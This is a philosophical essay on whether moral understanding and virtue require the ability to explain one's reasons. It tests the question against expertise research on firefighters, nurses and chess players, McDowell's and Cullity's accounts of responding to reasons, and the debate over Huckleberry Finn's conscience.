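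In a talk listed by the University of Oxford's *The Ockham Society* (2023), a speaker objected that articulacy sometimes makes a person less virtuous, as in situations that need modesty or an immediate response. On the speaker's view, a virtuous person has a general capacity to state her reasons but cannot exercise it in some situations. The urgent cases are not much of a problem for Hills, who requires only that a person be able to explain herself. Someone who pulls a child out of the road can do that afterwards. Modesty is a harder case if having a clear view of her own merits would make a person less modest. But her reason for staying silent at dinner may be that the evening is for her friend, and she can be clear about that without thinking about her merits.

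The nurse raises a more serious difficulty. She draws the right conclusions in both new and familiar cases, and she might well recognise an explanation if somebody offered it. If the colleague asked, "Was it that they hadn't taken it in?", she might say "Yes, that was it", and she might reject the suggestion that she had just been tired. She would then have most of the abilities on the list and lack only the ability to produce the explanation unprompted. It seems odd to say that she has no understanding. If she has some, we need to know how much understanding virtue requires, and we can't learn that from the list alone. The compass image doesn't help Hills here either, since a compass points north without explaining why.

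### Do the abilities capture what a good person grasps?

Sliwa thinks Hills's account is too narrow, partly because it cannot explain why first-hand experience matters. She takes moral understanding to be the ability to know right from wrong. A nurse who has sat at her own father's deathbed may understand something about such families that a well-read trainee does not, even if the two give identical explanations. By Sliwa's standard, the nurse understands a good deal because she can tell what to do. Hills would probably reply that this standard makes understanding too easy to acquire, since the trainee also knew from her senior that she should wait. But the trainee knew this about only one family, and the ability to know right from wrong must also work without anyone to ask.

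Belkoniene (2024), in *Moral understanding*, tests the abilities Hills describes against problem cases and proposes that grasping a moral reason is a kind of knowledge based on "moral appreciation", which involves a person's feelings and motives. *The Role of Affect in Moral Grasp and Understanding* argues that an account of understanding based on feeling has significant advantages over the rationalist account and could even serve as the rationalist account's foundation. Both proposals fit the thought that someone who could recite every reason for sparing the family but was indifferent to all of them would be missing something. Dishaw's journalist, who weighs every consideration correctly and then decides to lie, falls short in a different way.

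These two characters show at most that being able to explain isn't enough for moral understanding. Hills could accept that and add feeling, or good judgment, to her list. But the articulacy requirement is that being able to explain is necessary, and to refute it a critic needs an example of someone who understands and cannot explain. Belkoniene's proposal allows for such a person but doesn't prove that one exists. If grasp depends on appreciation, the nurse may fully appreciate the family's state and be unable to put it into words. But Belkoniene also treats grasp as knowledge, and someone could still insist that knowing a reason means being able to state it.

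Hills later calls it promising to identify moral understanding with moral perception, in *Is moral understanding a kind of moral vision?* (2024). People often see things they cannot describe, such as what makes one face look like another, so if understanding is a kind of seeing, it may not require words, and the nurse might have it. *The Shape of Moral Understanding* (2025), a Columbia dissertation, also gives perception a large role, but adds the concepts people use to make sense of the world and the language in which they express them. On that view, a nurse with few words for what families go through might also notice less.

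### Explaining as a way of avoiding mistakes

Unlike these arguments, Cheng-hung Tsai's depends on inarticulate people choosing badly. Tsai finds Annas's argument unconvincing and argues instead that practice alone equips a person to succeed in a limited variety of situations. Someone who can also state the principles behind what she does can say why a certain way of doing it would fail, so she can judge the risks in advance and succeed in a greater variety of situations. Because moral failures are serious, Tsai concludes that ethical expertise requires articulacy.

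Tsai is responding to Stichter, who distinguishes why we ask moral experts to explain themselves from what makes them experts. If Tsai is right, the two are connected, because explaining themselves helps experts use their expertise well.

Suppose that some months later the nurse meets another family, just as stunned as the first, who ask what their father's last days will be like. The daughter mentions that her brother lives abroad and is waiting to hear whether he should book a flight. One of the nurse's colleagues can explain that she usually waits because people in this state can't take in any more and nothing has to be decided that night. She can check whether both reasons apply here, and she finds that the second doesn't, because the brother has to decide about his flight. So she tells the daughter straight away how little time there may be. A nurse who goes by feel might respond to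 the family's faces and wait until morning as before, so that the brother arrives too late.

But she might instead hear the remark about the flight and feel at once that this evening is different. The example shows how articulacy can prevent a mistake, which is a good reason to teach nurses to put their reasons into words. It doesn't show that a nurse who can't do so must make the mistake. Tsai compares a practical ability with the same ability plus articulacy, and unsurprisingly the second does better. Ten more years on the ward or a wise friend to telephone would also help, but that doesn't make either a requirement for expertise.

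The seriousness of morality may well justify a higher standard, just as we expect more reliability from pilots than from cyclists. But a nurse who met that standard without being able to explain their choices would still have met it. Tsai's argument establishes that articulacy is useful, perhaps very useful. To show that it is necessary, Tsai would have to show that nobody can become reliable enough without it.

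In a footnote to *Wisdom as Knowing How to Live Well*, Tsai (2023) distinguishes three ways of knowing that something is so. Explicit knowledge is knowledge a person can consciously express. Implicit knowledge is knowledge she is not aware of as she acts but can retrieve when asked. Tacit knowledge is knowledge she can never become aware of. The colleague who checked her reason had to be able to retrieve it, but she could have checked it silently. So the argument gives more support to requiring that a person can bring her reason to mind than to requiring that she can tell it to anyone. Of the four grades, Tsai requires the second, because the expert must know why her method works, and the third, because she must know in which other cases it would fail. If the nurse knows why she waited, her knowledge seems to be tacit, although she may just not have found the words yet.

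In *Wisdom*, Tsai (2022) extends the idea from ethical expertise to wisdom, understood as skill in living well. In the first version of his theory, a wise person knows what well-being consists of, knows the best means to it, and reliably succeeds in living well. This version includes nothing about explaining. Tsai then argues that wisdom has two levels, a practical skill of living and a second skill of explaining the first. This fits his general account of know-how, adapted from Gilbert Ryle, in which knowing how to do something combines a practical skill with an intellectual one. On this theory, the ability to explain is part of wisdom and also helps a person act wisely.

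The argument from success is in one respect stronger for a whole life than for ethical expertise. A nurse sees many families and can often use what she learns from one with the next. Most people choose a career or bury a parent only a few times, so they have less chance to learn by repetition and more need to reason about new situations. But one of Tsai's own examples counts against the second level. He imagines someone who has all of Michael Phelps's factual knowledge about swimming but cannot move through water. Tsai says this person is not a swimmer, though he might be an expert at teaching others to swim, which is not the goal of the swimming skill. By the same reasoning, a person who lives well but cannot explain how seems to have achieved the goal of wisdom and to lack only the skill of teaching it. Tsai can reply that in living well, unlike in swimming, people cannot get far enough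 without the skill of explaining how. That is partly a claim about what experience can do for people without explanations, and it needs evidence from people who are good at something.

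## Can experts perform well without being able to say how or why?

The best-known account of skill that experts cannot explain comes from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer. They set out five stages of learning in *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition* (1980) and extended them to ethics in *Towards a phenomenology of ethical expertise* (1991).

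Driving is one of their main examples. A novice follows rules that anyone could apply, such as changing gear at a certain speed. An advanced beginner has heard enough engines to use a looser guideline, such as shifting up when the motor sounds as if it is racing, and no description could replace hearing a few examples. By the third stage, competence, the driver notices more than she can attend to, so she chooses a goal and considers only what bears on it. On a curved exit ramp, she considers her speed and the road surface, concludes that she is going too fast, and decides what to do with her foot. She also starts to care how things turn out, and a skid leaves her shaken. A proficient driver immediately feels that she is going too fast but still has to decide whether to brake. At the fifth stage, expertise, she lifts her foot off the accelerator without having to decide to.

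Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus write that the expert "does not reason." They think he doesn't apply rules or compare options either, but does what has normally worked. They limit this claim to familiar situations, which they think make up most of an expert's day.

If they are right, experts might explain themselves badly because they applied no rule and so have none to report. Rousse and Dreyfus (2021), in *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition*, add a stage of mastery and say that experienced cooks often can't break a familiar dish down into steps for a beginner. They don't regard this as a failure, because they think learners have to let go of rules and explanations to advance. This is nearly the opposite of Annas's view that learners get beyond copying by asking for reasons.

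But a person can have a reason without applying a rule. If someone asks the expert driver why she slowed down, she will probably say that she was going too fast for the bend. She has then identified the feature that mattered and why, though she may be unable to give a general rule for how fast is too fast. So the brothers' account is a much stronger objection to the demand for principles than to the demand for reasons.

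### From driving to ethics

Dreyfus and Dreyfus argue that if their model is correct, and if acting ethically is a form of expertise, then people should learn to act ethically in similar stages. They imagine a child who has learned never to lie, and so tells a killer where her friend is hiding. After the friend's death, she learns from her regret to make an exception when the truth would get someone seriously hurt. She later finds that this guideline fails too, and after enough experience she lies or tells the truth as the situation requires, without consulting any guideline.

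Drivers learn from skids and chess players from lost games, but Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus admit that it is harder to say what counts as failure in ethics. They answer that an ethical expert does what people already accepted as ethical experts do and approve of. They grant that this definition is circular but deny that it is viciously so.

The brothers draw support from the psychologist Carol Gilligan, who studied how people respond to moral dilemmas. In one, a man named Heinz cannot afford a drug his wife needs to stay alive and must decide whether to steal it. Lawrence Kohlberg, who devised the dilemma, gave the highest scores to people who reasoned from universal principles, and men tended to score higher than women. Gilligan thought that his scale had a male bias and that many women were approaching the problem differently. Some of them could not put their reasons into words. The brothers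 report that when Gilligan asked for the principles behind their actions, her more intuitive subjects offered banalities, such as that they tried to make the world a better place. The brothers say we should expect this of experts, since no theory explains a chess master's move either.

However, someone who had given the matter no thought might offer the same banality. And Amy, the subject they discuss most, did give reasons, even if she had no theory that ranked life above property. By Gilligan's account, she thought about how the wife would go on needing her husband, and looked for a solution that would not break off relations with the druggist. So the interviews give some grounds to doubt that good moral judgment needs principles, but they don't show that it can do without reasons.

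The brothers' account of wisdom also involves some talking. They say a wise person who feels sure of her intuition will still try to dislodge it by going back over how she came to see things that way. If it survives, she and people who disagree with her will tell each other the stories that led them to their views. A nurse who could say only "It was not the moment" could not take part in that conversation. She would need to be able to say what she had noticed and when, though she wouldn't need principles.

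### What researchers found when they asked experts

Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus tested their claim that chess masters can play well without calculating on Julio Kaplan, an international master. He played a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move while adding up numbers beeped to him at about one a second. Kaplan more than held his own over a series of games. This suggests that he was not calculating in the ordinary way, although he was only one player and the brothers don't give the scores. They also don't say whether anyone asked him to explain his moves afterwards, so we can't tell how well he could have explained them.

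Larger studies of chess support the same conclusion. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, reviews them. Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Klein focused on how well it can work. Adriaan de Groot found that grandmasters quickly identified the most promising moves, while mediocre players often didn't consider the best ones at all. William Chase and Herbert Simon estimated that a master can recognise between 50,000 and 100,000 patterns. Simon concluded that intuition is simply recognition, like a child's ability to tell a dog from a cat, which she also can't explain.

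Klein began with firefighters. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988), he, Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 officers, with an average of 23 years' experience, about 32 difficult incidents. The researchers identified 156 points at which an officer could have acted differently, and asked what the options were and why he chose as he did. At 127 of these points, the officer had recognised a familiar kind of situation and done what he usually did in it, without considering an alternative. Officers weighed options at only 18 points, and at the other 11 they had to invent something. Eight of the 18 came from one enormous fire at an oil pumping station, which burned for almost a week and was unlike anything the local crews had seen.

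Klein and his colleagues called this recognition-primed decision making. In the version Kahneman and Klein describe, the commander also imagines how the plan will play out, and changes or drops it if he foresees a problem. This is a kind of reasoning, so Klein's commander thinks more than the Dreyfus brothers' expert does.

One officer led a crew into a burning house and sprayed what looked like the source of the fire, with little effect. The house was getting very hot and strangely quiet. He had no idea what was going on, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire had been in the basement. He credited a "sixth sense", but Klein and colleagues think he noticed that the fire wasn't behaving as expected, because a fire that hot should have been louder and responded to the water. On the four grades, he could point to the features that mattered but could not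 say why they mattered. Another officer could explain his decision. He moved a crowd back from a burning apartment building because there was a billboard near the roof and he remembered another one falling.

The study is therefore better evidence that experts seldom compare options than that they can't give reasons. The researchers were not trying to establish whether the decisions were correct, and they did not formally check whether different people would code the interviews the same way. They also relied on what the officers remembered and reported. If experts describe their own thinking badly, we should be cautious when they say they considered no alternatives.

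To argue against Annas, Stichter quotes a case from Patricia Benner, who applied the Dreyfus model to nursing. A psychiatric nurse tells a doctor that a patient is psychotic, but says, "I don't always know how to legitimize that statement." She adds that she is never wrong. She has been getting some training in how to talk about such things, but doubts that what she sees can really be described. According to Benner, the nurse has more than 15 years' experience, is well respected by doctors and other nurses, and is reliably right.

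The claim that Benner's nurse is "never wrong" is hard to believe, and Stichter doesn't quite believe it either. Kahneman and Klein discuss a study that gives a reason for doubt. Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality test profiles whether 861 patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then built a statistical model of each clinician's judgments and tried it on new cases. The models nearly always did better than the clinicians they were based on, apparently because the clinicians were inconsistent. Benner's nurse judges patients she meets in person, which is a different task, and she may be much better at it. But the evidence that she is right seems to be mostly her reputation.

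Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter's study of nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit doesn't have this weakness. They found that the nurses could detect life-threatening infections in babies before blood tests came back positive, but at first could not describe how they did it. By questioning the nurses in detail about particular incidents, the researchers identified a range of signs. Some had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Crandall later confirmed the findings with nurses from another hospital and helped create a programme that teaches the signs to new nurses.

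Richard Clark and his colleagues have measured how much experts leave out when they describe their work. They ask surgeons to describe a procedure unaided, and compare the description with a fuller list of steps compiled from structured interviews with several experts. They report that surgeons typically omit around 70 percent of the decisions. But the fuller list also comes from experts, so a surgeon who leaves out a decision when she describes the whole operation may remember it when asked a specific question, such as what she does if the bleeding won't stop.

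Experts evidently say little when asked a general question, and considerably more when an interviewer goes through one case with them slowly. A colleague pressed the nurse who waited until morning only a little before giving up. An interviewer with two hours might have learned from the nurse that the daughter kept asking the same question. Still, the neonatal nurses were already detecting infections before anyone helped them explain how. So in at least some kinds of skilled work, people can perform very well without being able to explain themselves unaided.

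### Is the inarticulate expert a counterexample?

Stichter concludes that the articulacy requirement doesn't fit real experts. If experts had to be able to justify their decisions, Benner's nurse would not count as an expert, and he thinks it makes more sense to drop the requirement than to deny her expertise. She is an expert because she reliably acts well. Being virtuous is also mainly a matter of acting well, so if virtue is like a skill, it shouldn't require articulacy either.

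Annas replies that some of these people have only a technique or a natural talent, rather than a skill. She says the rest do have skills, but ones that, unlike virtue, don't require being able to say how or why one acts as one does. She says this of gardeners.

Whether the first reply works depends on what "technique" and "talent" mean. If a technique is any ability that its owner can't explain, no nurse could be a counterexample, and the claim that skilled people can explain themselves is true by definition. To avoid this, Annas needs to define techniques and talents without mentioning explanation. A technique might plausibly be a fixed routine, like tying a shoelace, and a talent might be an ability that someone has without needing to learn it. But then the reply doesn't apply to these nurses. Dealing with psychotic patients isn't a fixed routine, because the patients differ from one another,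 and nurses have to learn the early signs of infection in a premature baby.

The second reply is better because it is not true by definition and it protects the requirement from the example of Benner's nurse. But Annas still has to explain how virtue differs from skills like this nurse's, and Stichter has to show that virtue is similar to them.

Firefighting, like virtue, requires balancing several goals. Swartwood, in *Wisdom as an Expert Skill*, points out that firefighters have to balance the safety of the crew, the safety of the public and the protection of property, and that these goals sometimes conflict. Klein's officers balanced them in seconds, mostly without comparing options. This casts doubt on the idea that people might be able to spot an infection without reasons, as a neonatal nurse does, but not balance honesty against kindness without them, because the nurse is looking for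 one thing and virtue involves weighing everything that matters. Firefighting is still narrower than living well.

### Experts who also think

Swartwood thinks Annas and Stichter each describe part of what an expert can do. He criticises Stichter for relying on the Dreyfus brothers, whose work draws on descriptions of skills like driving. Wisdom involves complicated choices that are hard to carry out, so he compares it with expertise in fields that involve similar choices, such as firefighting, where he finds five abilities.

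A nurse with all five abilities would often see at once what to do (intuitive ability). When she didn't, or when her first impression seemed wrong, she could think it through (deliberative ability). She would know when to trust that impression and when to stop and think (meta-cognitive ability). She could manage her own dread of the conversation well enough to go back in the morning as promised (self-regulative ability), and she would know how to get better at such conversations (self-cultivation ability).

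According to Swartwood, these abilities go together because of human limitations. People lack the time and attention to reason through every complicated situation, so they need to recognise many of them quickly. Quick recognition is sometimes mistaken, so they also need deliberation to correct it and a way to decide which to use. He infers that wisdom in real people will very probably include all five abilities. The inference is reasonable, but it extends a pattern found among firefighters, chess players and athletes to wisdom, where researchers have no agreed way to identify experts.

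Swartwood says in a footnote that experts have a conscious grasp of reasons, which they can put into words to some extent. That seems right for decisions they have deliberated about, since people can usually report at least some of what they consciously considered. But the nurse did not deliberate at the bedside. Swartwood's account allows for a wise nurse who can't explain that decision but can explain a harder one she deliberated about last month. It is much harder to reconcile with a wise nurse who can't explain any of her decisions. This is a weaker requirement than Annas's, and the research on experts supports it better.

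Barbara Montero, a philosopher and former ballet dancer, challenges the Dreyfus brothers more directly. She argues that the best performers often think about what they are doing as they perform, and that this need not make them worse. She thinks we can learn little about concert performance from driving to work, because the driver stopped trying to improve years ago. Rousse and Dreyfus reply that everyday and elite skills are fundamentally alike, since in both people develop a familiarity that guides them through typical situations. The nurse's work probably includes both kinds of skill. She greets patients without thinking about it, but she may have been trying for 20 years to get better at telling families that someone is dying.

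White, in *Hubert Dreyfus*, raises the related worry that the emphasis on effortless action leaves too little room for experts who deliberately try to learn something new. He thinks the Dreyfus model can make room for them, because people often come to do something without trying by first trying deliberately. Stichter has also moved in this direction, giving deliberation a place in skilled action in his 2018 book. At least one critic has complained that the book makes virtue too intellectual.

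All this makes it hard to deny that experts reason. It supports less strongly the claim that they can explain what they do, because a dancer may be thinking hard about the line of her arm without thinking anything she could usefully tell an audience.

### When can we trust an expert who can't explain?

Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree about intuition but found that they mostly agreed. They think intuition becomes reliably skilled only under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to contain signs of what is going on or what will happen next, and the person must have had enough opportunity to learn those signs, with good feedback. Fighting fires and caring for sick babies meet the first condition. The stock market doesn't, because if there were a public sign that a share was about to rise, the price would already have risen. Philip Tetlock found that experts' long-term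 political forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from their environment. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed to sense which of his patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he spread the disease himself. Each new case then made him look more perceptive.

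Feeling sure doesn't help distinguish skill from luck, because a bad intuition can feel exactly like a good one. Kahneman and Klein therefore advise judging an intuition by the environment and the person's history of learning in it. They don't require the person to be able to explain the intuition. By their standard, a neonatal nurse who can't say what she noticed deserves more trust about infections than a political forecaster deserves about the next 20 years, even if the forecaster can give reasons at length.

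They also note that professionals are often skilled at some parts of their work and not others, and give nurses as an example. James Shanteau reviewed research on many occupations and found that nurses performed well at some tasks and poorly at others. So we should ask whether to trust each judgment behind the nurse's decision to wait, rather than whether to trust her in general.

One of these was that the family had not taken in the news. The signs are fairly regular. Stunned people repeat a question, or stare at the speaker without responding. She also finds out quickly when she is wrong, because a family she thought was calm will come back an hour later having understood nothing. After 20 years she has probably seen hundreds of such families. Her colleague can reasonably trust her about this without an explanation.

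Another was that the man would live until morning. Here too she gets clear feedback, because patients either survive the night or don't. The feedback isn't perfect, since a patient near death can die suddenly, but an experienced nurse should know that and allow for it.

It is harder for her to learn whether the family was better off waiting, because she never sees what would have happened if she had told them that evening. Most families leave the ward and don't return, and those who come back to thank her may not be typical. If she delays telling every frightened family and finds them calmer in the morning, she may conclude that waiting works, even if they would have been calmer by then anyway or had lain awake imagining something worse than the truth. Twenty years of this could make her more confident without making her any better at judging when to wait, much as the doctor's hunches seemed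 to improve with every infected patient.

She also judged, at least implicitly, that the family's need for time mattered more than their claim to an immediate answer. It is hard to see what feedback she could get on that judgment. If the family slept well, that doesn't show she was entitled to decide for them. The philosopher Daniel Jacobson, whose objection Swartwood reports, thinks this problem affects moral judgment generally. A chess player learns from losing, but the feedback we get on our moral decisions is often just the approval of the people around us, who may be wrong. If he is right, it is doubtful that anyone can acquire wisdom the way people acquire other expert skills.

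The Dreyfus brothers' standard of success makes the difficulty worse, since their ethical expert learns by coming to feel satisfaction and regret where other accepted experts would. On a ward where all the senior nurses kept bad news from families, a trainee would learn to do the same and to regret being frank. Selinger and Crease (2002) object that Hubert Dreyfus assumes experts have shed their prejudices during training. A nurse might wait longer with families who have foreign accents and sincerely believe that she was responding to their faces.

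Swartwood thinks his model can survive Jacobson's objection, but he doesn't explain in detail how. He suggests that wise people get feedback by reflecting on whether their judgments fit together, which could work in some cases. For example, the nurse might notice that she waited with some families but not with others who were just as stunned, a problem that no family was likely to report. To notice this, she would have to compare cases, and for that she would need some idea of what she had been responding to in each. She might manage this without talking to anyone, but a colleague who asked good questions would make it much easier.

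So we have more reason to ask the nurse to explain some parts of her decision than others. If she says that the family had not taken in the news, her record is probably better evidence than anything she could add. Her record is much weaker evidence on whether they were owed an answer that night. Reasons would not prove her right about this, since Tetlock's forecasters presumably had plenty of reasons too. But her colleague could at least examine them, and the son who thinks the decision was not hers would have something to respond to.

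## Can a person respond to moral reasons that she cannot state?

Some experts reliably do well without being able to say how, but reliable success is not enough for wisdom, since it might come from luck or reflex. A person responds to a reason when she is guided, non-accidentally, by a fact that counts in favour of what she does. If nobody can respond in this way to a fact she can't state, the nurse who waited until morning either could have stated her reason or did not act for one, and few people would call the latter wisdom.

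### Why a wise person's knowledge does not fit into rules

McDowell's kind person may think of his act only as "the thing to do", but he is aware that the situation requires it, and that awareness has to be enough to move him. Someone who would visit a sick neighbour only if others would hear about it is not being kind.

What such a person notices also changes what counts as a reason for him. Suppose someone realises that she must go back into danger to help a friend. McDowell thinks that if she is brave, her friend's need "silences" the risk, so that here and now the danger is no reason at all to stay away, rather than a reason that the need outweighs. On his view, someone who has to fight the urge to run shows only self-control. This account fits temptations better than it fits the nurse's choice. Her wish to go home may have given her no reason to put off the conversation, but the family's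 wish for an answer was still a reason to give them one, which is presumably why she told them when it would come.

McDowell, following Aristotle, denies that anyone could write down what a wise person knows as a set of principles. If he is right, she doesn't deduce what to do from principles and the facts in front of her, even principles she can't recite. However subtle the code, its author would eventually meet a case where applying it mechanically struck her as wrong, even though she hadn't changed her mind. Suppose the nurse's colleague drafts a rule: when a family has just had terrible news, leave further questions until morning. The rule fails for the family whose son abroad has to decide about a flight. She adds an exception for urgent decisions, and then meets a wife who has nothing to decide but will lie awake imagining her husband in agony unless someone tells her that the doctors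 can control his pain. The colleague can add another exception, but she saw that the rule had gone wrong before she had the exception, so she wasn't relying on the rule to see it.

McDowell uses an example from Wittgenstein to answer the objection that, without a rule, nothing makes her judgments consistent. A teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2. He writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000, continues with 1004 and 1008, and won't admit to a mistake. Everything he wrote up to 1000 fitted the ordinary rule, and he could have said sincerely, "I'm adding 2 each time." So having a formula doesn't by itself ensure that a person continues correctly. People go on in the same way because they share a sense of what is similar to what, an idea McDowell takes from the philosopher Stanley Cavell. If arithmetic depends on that shared sense too, the lack of a formula in ethics doesn't show that there is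 nothing to get right.

The comparison with mathematics is weak in one respect because, as McDowell admits in a note, mathematics has no hard cases, whereas two nurses with the same training may disagree about what to tell a family. When the arguments in such a dispute run out, somebody may say, "But don't you see?" McDowell thinks this can still be an appeal to reason. A fresh description of the case, or a reminder of what a concept is for, may persuade the other person without proving anything.

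McDowell gives strong grounds for rejecting a requirement to state principles that settle particular cases, or to offer a defence that would convince every doubter. But he gives hardly any reason to think that a wise person might be unable to name the fact that mattered. He imagines someone who misses a pleasant party to talk to a friend. Of all the facts this person could have dwelt on, the one that stands out is that his friend is in trouble and would welcome comfort. No rule could have settled in advance which fact should stand out, but once this one does, he can state it, and it is a good answer to anyone who asks why he missed the party.

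Talk of "seeing" what to do is also open to the objection that it relies on the authority of eyesight without justification. McDowell himself made this objection to philosophers who claimed to intuit moral truths. Daniel Jacobson thinks the best justification is to treat virtue as a kind of know-how, so that people learn to see what kindness requires by coming to feel its demands. But he thinks this fits poorly with McDowell's account, because people learn skills from feedback on things they already care about, whereas McDowell's virtuous person has a way of seeing that silences such concerns. Jacobson concludes that virtue ethics needs a more modest picture of good people. The nurse would fit that picture, since she may see very well what frightened families need and see less well in other situations.

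### Four kinds of wordless response

Cullity goes further than McDowell and argues that people can respond to facts they are unable to describe. The title of his paper "Stupid Goodness" comes from *Paradise Lost*. Satan finds Eve alone, and her innocence and beauty stun him. For a moment he admires her as he should, speechless and without any thought of revenge. Then he recovers and talks himself back into his plan.

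Cullity finds four kinds of response like this in ordinary life. One is recognition. Most people can tell that a face is Fred's but can't describe the features they recognise him by. Similarly, a small child who has learned that it was wrong to break another child's toy out of spite may see the same wrong in a torn drawing before she has a word for it. Another is the predictive hunch, such as a feeling that a building is dangerous or that a certain remark will put an embarrassed guest at ease.

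People also sense what fits a particular whole. The painter Turner poured on wet paint, then tore and scratched at the picture until a ship appeared. His corrections weren't random, but when someone asked him about one of his storms at sea, he said only that he hoped never to be out in another. Parents may sense in a similar way what would suit the life their child is already leading. Finally, we may love or admire someone for her nobility before we can say what is noble about her.

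Cullity thinks these people are responding to more reasons than the ones they can state. They can say "It looks like Fred" or "The building felt unsafe," and Cullity agrees that these are reasons. But the feeling about the building is reliable because the person is picking up facts about it, and those facts are also reasons to get out. That seems right about the fire officer who credited a sixth sense when he ordered his crew out of a burning house.

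In several of the moral examples, though, the person can't state a nonmoral part of the explanation. As Cullity notes, someone who rescues an awkward moment can usually say that he wanted to spare the guest embarrassment. He can't explain why that remark would do it, but he has still given his moral reason. The nurse might be similar if she could say that she wanted the family to be able to take in the answer, and couldn't explain only how she knew that they weren't ready. But in the story she can't say even that much. A closer match would be someone who can't state the moral part of the explanation.

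Mark Twain remembered responding to a moral reason he could not state. Holton's *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn* quotes his account of what he saw at age ten in Missouri, where slavery was legal. A man threw a lump of iron ore at an enslaved man for doing something awkwardly, and the enslaved man died within an hour. The boy took it for granted that an owner had the right to kill his slave. Yet the killing seemed wrong to him, though "why wrong I was not deep enough to explain". He could have described everything that happened and recited the doctrine that permitted it, but his feeling was sounder than the doctrine. Twain published this some fifty years later and may have improved the boy's feelings in memory, but it is not strange for a child to feel this way.

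### What separates the nurse from a lucky guesser?

Cullity holds that a person who does something is responding to a particular reason for doing it if she meets three conditions:

1. She is sensitive to the fact that gives her the reason, whether or not she has it explicitly in mind.
2. Because of that sensitivity, she believes that there is a reason to act in this way, or it at least seems to her that there is.
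3. This sensitivity and this belief or impression guide what she does, and not by accident.

Suppose the same family asks the same question of an agency nurse on her first night on the ward. She has no idea what to do, chooses at random to wait, and happens to use the same words as the first nurse.

The nurse is sensitive to the family's state if she would have treated a different family differently, for example by answering a calm widow at once. The guesser might say anything to the widow. A true belief about the family would not be enough to make the guesser sensitive to its state. Cullity imagines a man who rushes home because a prankster has told him that his house is on fire, and finds that it really is. His belief was true but had no connection with the fire. In the same way, a nurse who assumed that every family is too stunned to listen would be right about this one without having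 noticed anything.

The second condition is that waiting must strike her as the thing to do. Cullity describes a poisoner who sees that someone is ill and takes the opportunity to poison him, but mistakenly gives him a drug that saves his life. The illness was a reason to help the man, and it prompted what the poisoner did, but it didn't strike him as a reason to help. When the nurse says "It was not the moment," she doesn't identify her reason, but she does report that there seemed to be one. The guesser could not honestly say the same, because nothing about the evening struck her as calling for delay.

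The third condition excludes several kinds of accident. In an example that Cullity adapts from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, a man who is driving sees an assassin threatening his uncle. The thought that he must save his uncle upsets him so much that he starts to shake, loses control of the car and runs the assassin over. Similarly, a nurse might see that a family had heard enough and be so distressed that she lost her voice. The answer would then wait until morning, but not because she made sure that it did. If the son had followed the nurse in the story into the corridor and asked again, she would have found another gentle way to put him off, whereas the guesser might have told him everything.

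A person can also start from one reason and end up acting on another. A man reaches for the phone because it is his wedding anniversary, starts thinking about his marriage, and calls a divorce lawyer. Similarly, the nurse might have noticed the family's state, then thought about how much she dreaded the conversation, and put it off because of that dread, as her colleague half suspects. Cullity therefore requires that the family's state still be guiding her when she acts.

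So the nurse could have been responding to a reason that she can't state. Whether she was depends on how she behaves over many evenings, so her colleague would learn more by watching her with other families than by asking her about this one. The three conditions also apply to one reason at a time, so a nurse who meets them may still not judge well overall. She might respond to a family's shock but fail to notice that a brother needs to book a flight.

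### What stopped Huckleberry Finn?

Cullity allows that a situation may seem to call for an act even to someone who believes he has no reason to do it. Cullity has in mind the hero of Twain's *Huckleberry Finn* (1884), whom philosophers have discussed for fifty years.

Huck, a boy of 13 or 14, is running away from a violent father. He drifts down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. When Jim thinks they have almost reached free territory, he says he will buy his wife and children, or get an abolitionist to steal them. Huck's conscience torments him for helping Jim, and he sets off in a canoe to report him. He soon meets two armed men hunting for runaways, and they ask whether the man on the raft is black or white. Huck tries to tell them, but the words won't come. "He's white," he says, and keeps them away with a lie about smallpox.

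Jonathan Bennett, who introduced the episode to philosophers in 1974, describes a conflict between Huck's sympathy for Jim and the bad morality he has learned from a slave-owning society. Bennett holds that sympathy is only a feeling and involves no judgment about what one ought to do. Holton replies that if a mere feeling moved Huck, it is hard to see why readers think so well of him. Bennett also recommends that people check their principles against their sympathies, but Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, points out that Huck's sympathies are a poor check. When Jim talks of having his children stolen from their owner, Huck feels sorry for the owner, a stranger who has never harmed him, and not for the children.

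Nomy Arpaly gives Huck more credit. She thinks that on the raft he keeps taking in evidence that Jim is a person just like him, without ever thinking it over, and that this stops him from giving Jim up. Jim's being a person is also what makes protecting him right, so Huck acts for the right reason while believing that he is doing wrong. Arpaly contrasts Huck with Ron, a Jewish extremist who wants to kill Tamara and holds back only because she is Jewish. Ron deserves no credit, because Tamara's being Jewish is not what makes killing her wrong.

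James Montmarquet argues that Huck doesn't deserve praise, because he doesn't believe he should help Jim and so can't be acting on that belief. Taylor (2012), in *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy*, answers that many of our everyday moral responses to other people don't depend on moral beliefs about them. He also reverses Arpaly's explanation, arguing that Huck's sense of Jim's humanity comes from the way he responds to Jim. This is plausible for some ordinary cases, such as when someone grabs a stumbling stranger by the arm without first concluding that strangers matter.

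It is hard to know what Huck had taken in. Clarke suggests that he had unconsciously concluded only that Jim deserved somewhat better treatment than slaves usually got. This would explain the lie just as well, but by Arpaly's own standard it would earn Huck no praise. Clarke's main evidence comes from the end of the book, where Jim is a prisoner on a plantation and Huck could easily free him. Instead, Huck joins his friend Tom Sawyer in a three-week game of make-believe escape. They fill Jim's cabin with rats, spiders and snakes, and hide a piece of a brass candlestick in his food, which badly damages his teeth. Later Jim gives up his chance to escape so that a doctor can treat Tom's bullet wound, and Huck decides, "I knowed he was white inside".

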